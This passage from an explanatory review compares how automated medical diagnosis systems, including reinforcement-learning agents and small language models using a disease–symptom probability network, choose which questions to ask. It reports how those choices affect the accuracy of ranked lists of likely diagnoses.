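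The training goal can also change how many questions a program asks. AARLC asked 6.7 questions on average when it was trained to predict the true disease and 25.8 when it was trained to predict the reference list, and the share of symptoms and history it uncovered rose from 33% to 55%. A program that needs only one diagnosis can stop before it has found out enough to justify a whole list.

AARLC also earns a reward during training whenever the entropy of its list falls. *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* (2022) objects that lowering entropy isn't enough if the list is becoming less accurate. CASANDE instead earns rewards for moving closer to the reference list, considering a range of diseases early on, and ruling out severe ones. But removing all these extra rewards only lowered its agreement with the reference lists from 94.2% to 93.1%, so most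 of its success evidently came from learning to reproduce those lists.

### Other tests of question choice

*Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system for traditional Chinese medicine that uses tongue images and the pulse, then asks about symptoms. One comparison kept the classifier, cases and answers the same and changed only the order of the questions. Adapting the order to each patient gave a top-1 accuracy of 65.8% and a top-3 accuracy of 90.8%, compared with 59.5% and 87.3% for a fixed order. A better question order alone can therefore improve both the first place and the rest of a short list.

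In *Active Diagnosis via AUC Maximization*, Bellala, Stanley and colleagues (2012) chose questions directly for their effect on a ranking. They wanted to find faulty computers in a network by sending test signals through groups of computers. They scored each ranking by the area under the ROC curve, which is the share of faulty-working pairs in which the faulty computer ranks higher. If a patient has exactly one of four listed diseases, the score is 1 when that disease is ranked first, 2/3 when second, 1/3 when third and 0 when fourth.

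To save computing time, Bellala and colleagues chose each test as if exactly one computer were faulty, although several could be. Under this assumption the probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one computer's probability lowers the others'. They argue that choosing tests to reduce entropy then favours testing computers that already look faulty, which is risky early on, when those computers may be working. In three simulated networks, when both methods assumed a single fault, choosing tests to improve the ranking produced better rankings than choosing them to reduce entropy. But an entropy method that allowed for several faults did about as well as the ranking method on the two networks small enough to run it. Much of the trouble therefore came from assuming a single fault, which a doctor also does when the probabilities on a list of diagnoses add up to 1.

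The most direct test of greedy information gain on ranked lists is by Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026), in *ProbMedTOD*. They had a language model build a network of probabilities linking diseases to symptoms and risk factors. Smaller models then used the network to question simulated patients, including 197 based on the hospital notes of real people with lung or heart conditions. These are the results for Qwen3-4B on the hospital notes:

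| How the program chose questions | Mean reciprocal rank | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.46 | 36% | 61% |
| Greedy information gain | 0.45 | 31% | 69% |
| The model, after seeing the network's probabilities | 0.55 | 45% | 71% |

Choosing questions by information gain put the right disease on the list of five more often than the model alone did, but in first place less often. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so mean reciprocal rank hardly changed. BED-LLM showed roughly the reverse pattern in Zhou and colleagues' test, where its leading diagnosis was usually right but the rest of its list was poor.

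The results varied a lot between models. On 882 DDXPlus patients, choosing questions by information gain raised the mean reciprocal rank of the weakest model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, from 0.27 to 0.39. The same model reached 0.31 when it chose questions itself after seeing the network's probabilities. For the larger Qwen3-32B, choosing by information gain lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.51.

Saley and colleagues attribute the worse ranking to greedy questioning, which doesn't plan ahead. Inaccurate probabilities may also contribute. The network was badly overconfident until the researchers rescaled its probabilities, and when the probability of the leading disease is too high, estimates of how much information each question would provide are wrong.

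Saley and colleagues also separated the effects of the two stages of their main method. When Qwen3-4B was given the network's probabilities only while choosing questions, its top-5 accuracy on the hospital notes rose from 61% to 70%, but its top-1 accuracy rose only from 36% to 37%. When it was also given them while writing the final list, top-1 accuracy reached 45% and top-5 accuracy 71%. For this model, better questions mostly helped get the right disease onto the list, and using the probabilities to write the list helped rank it first.
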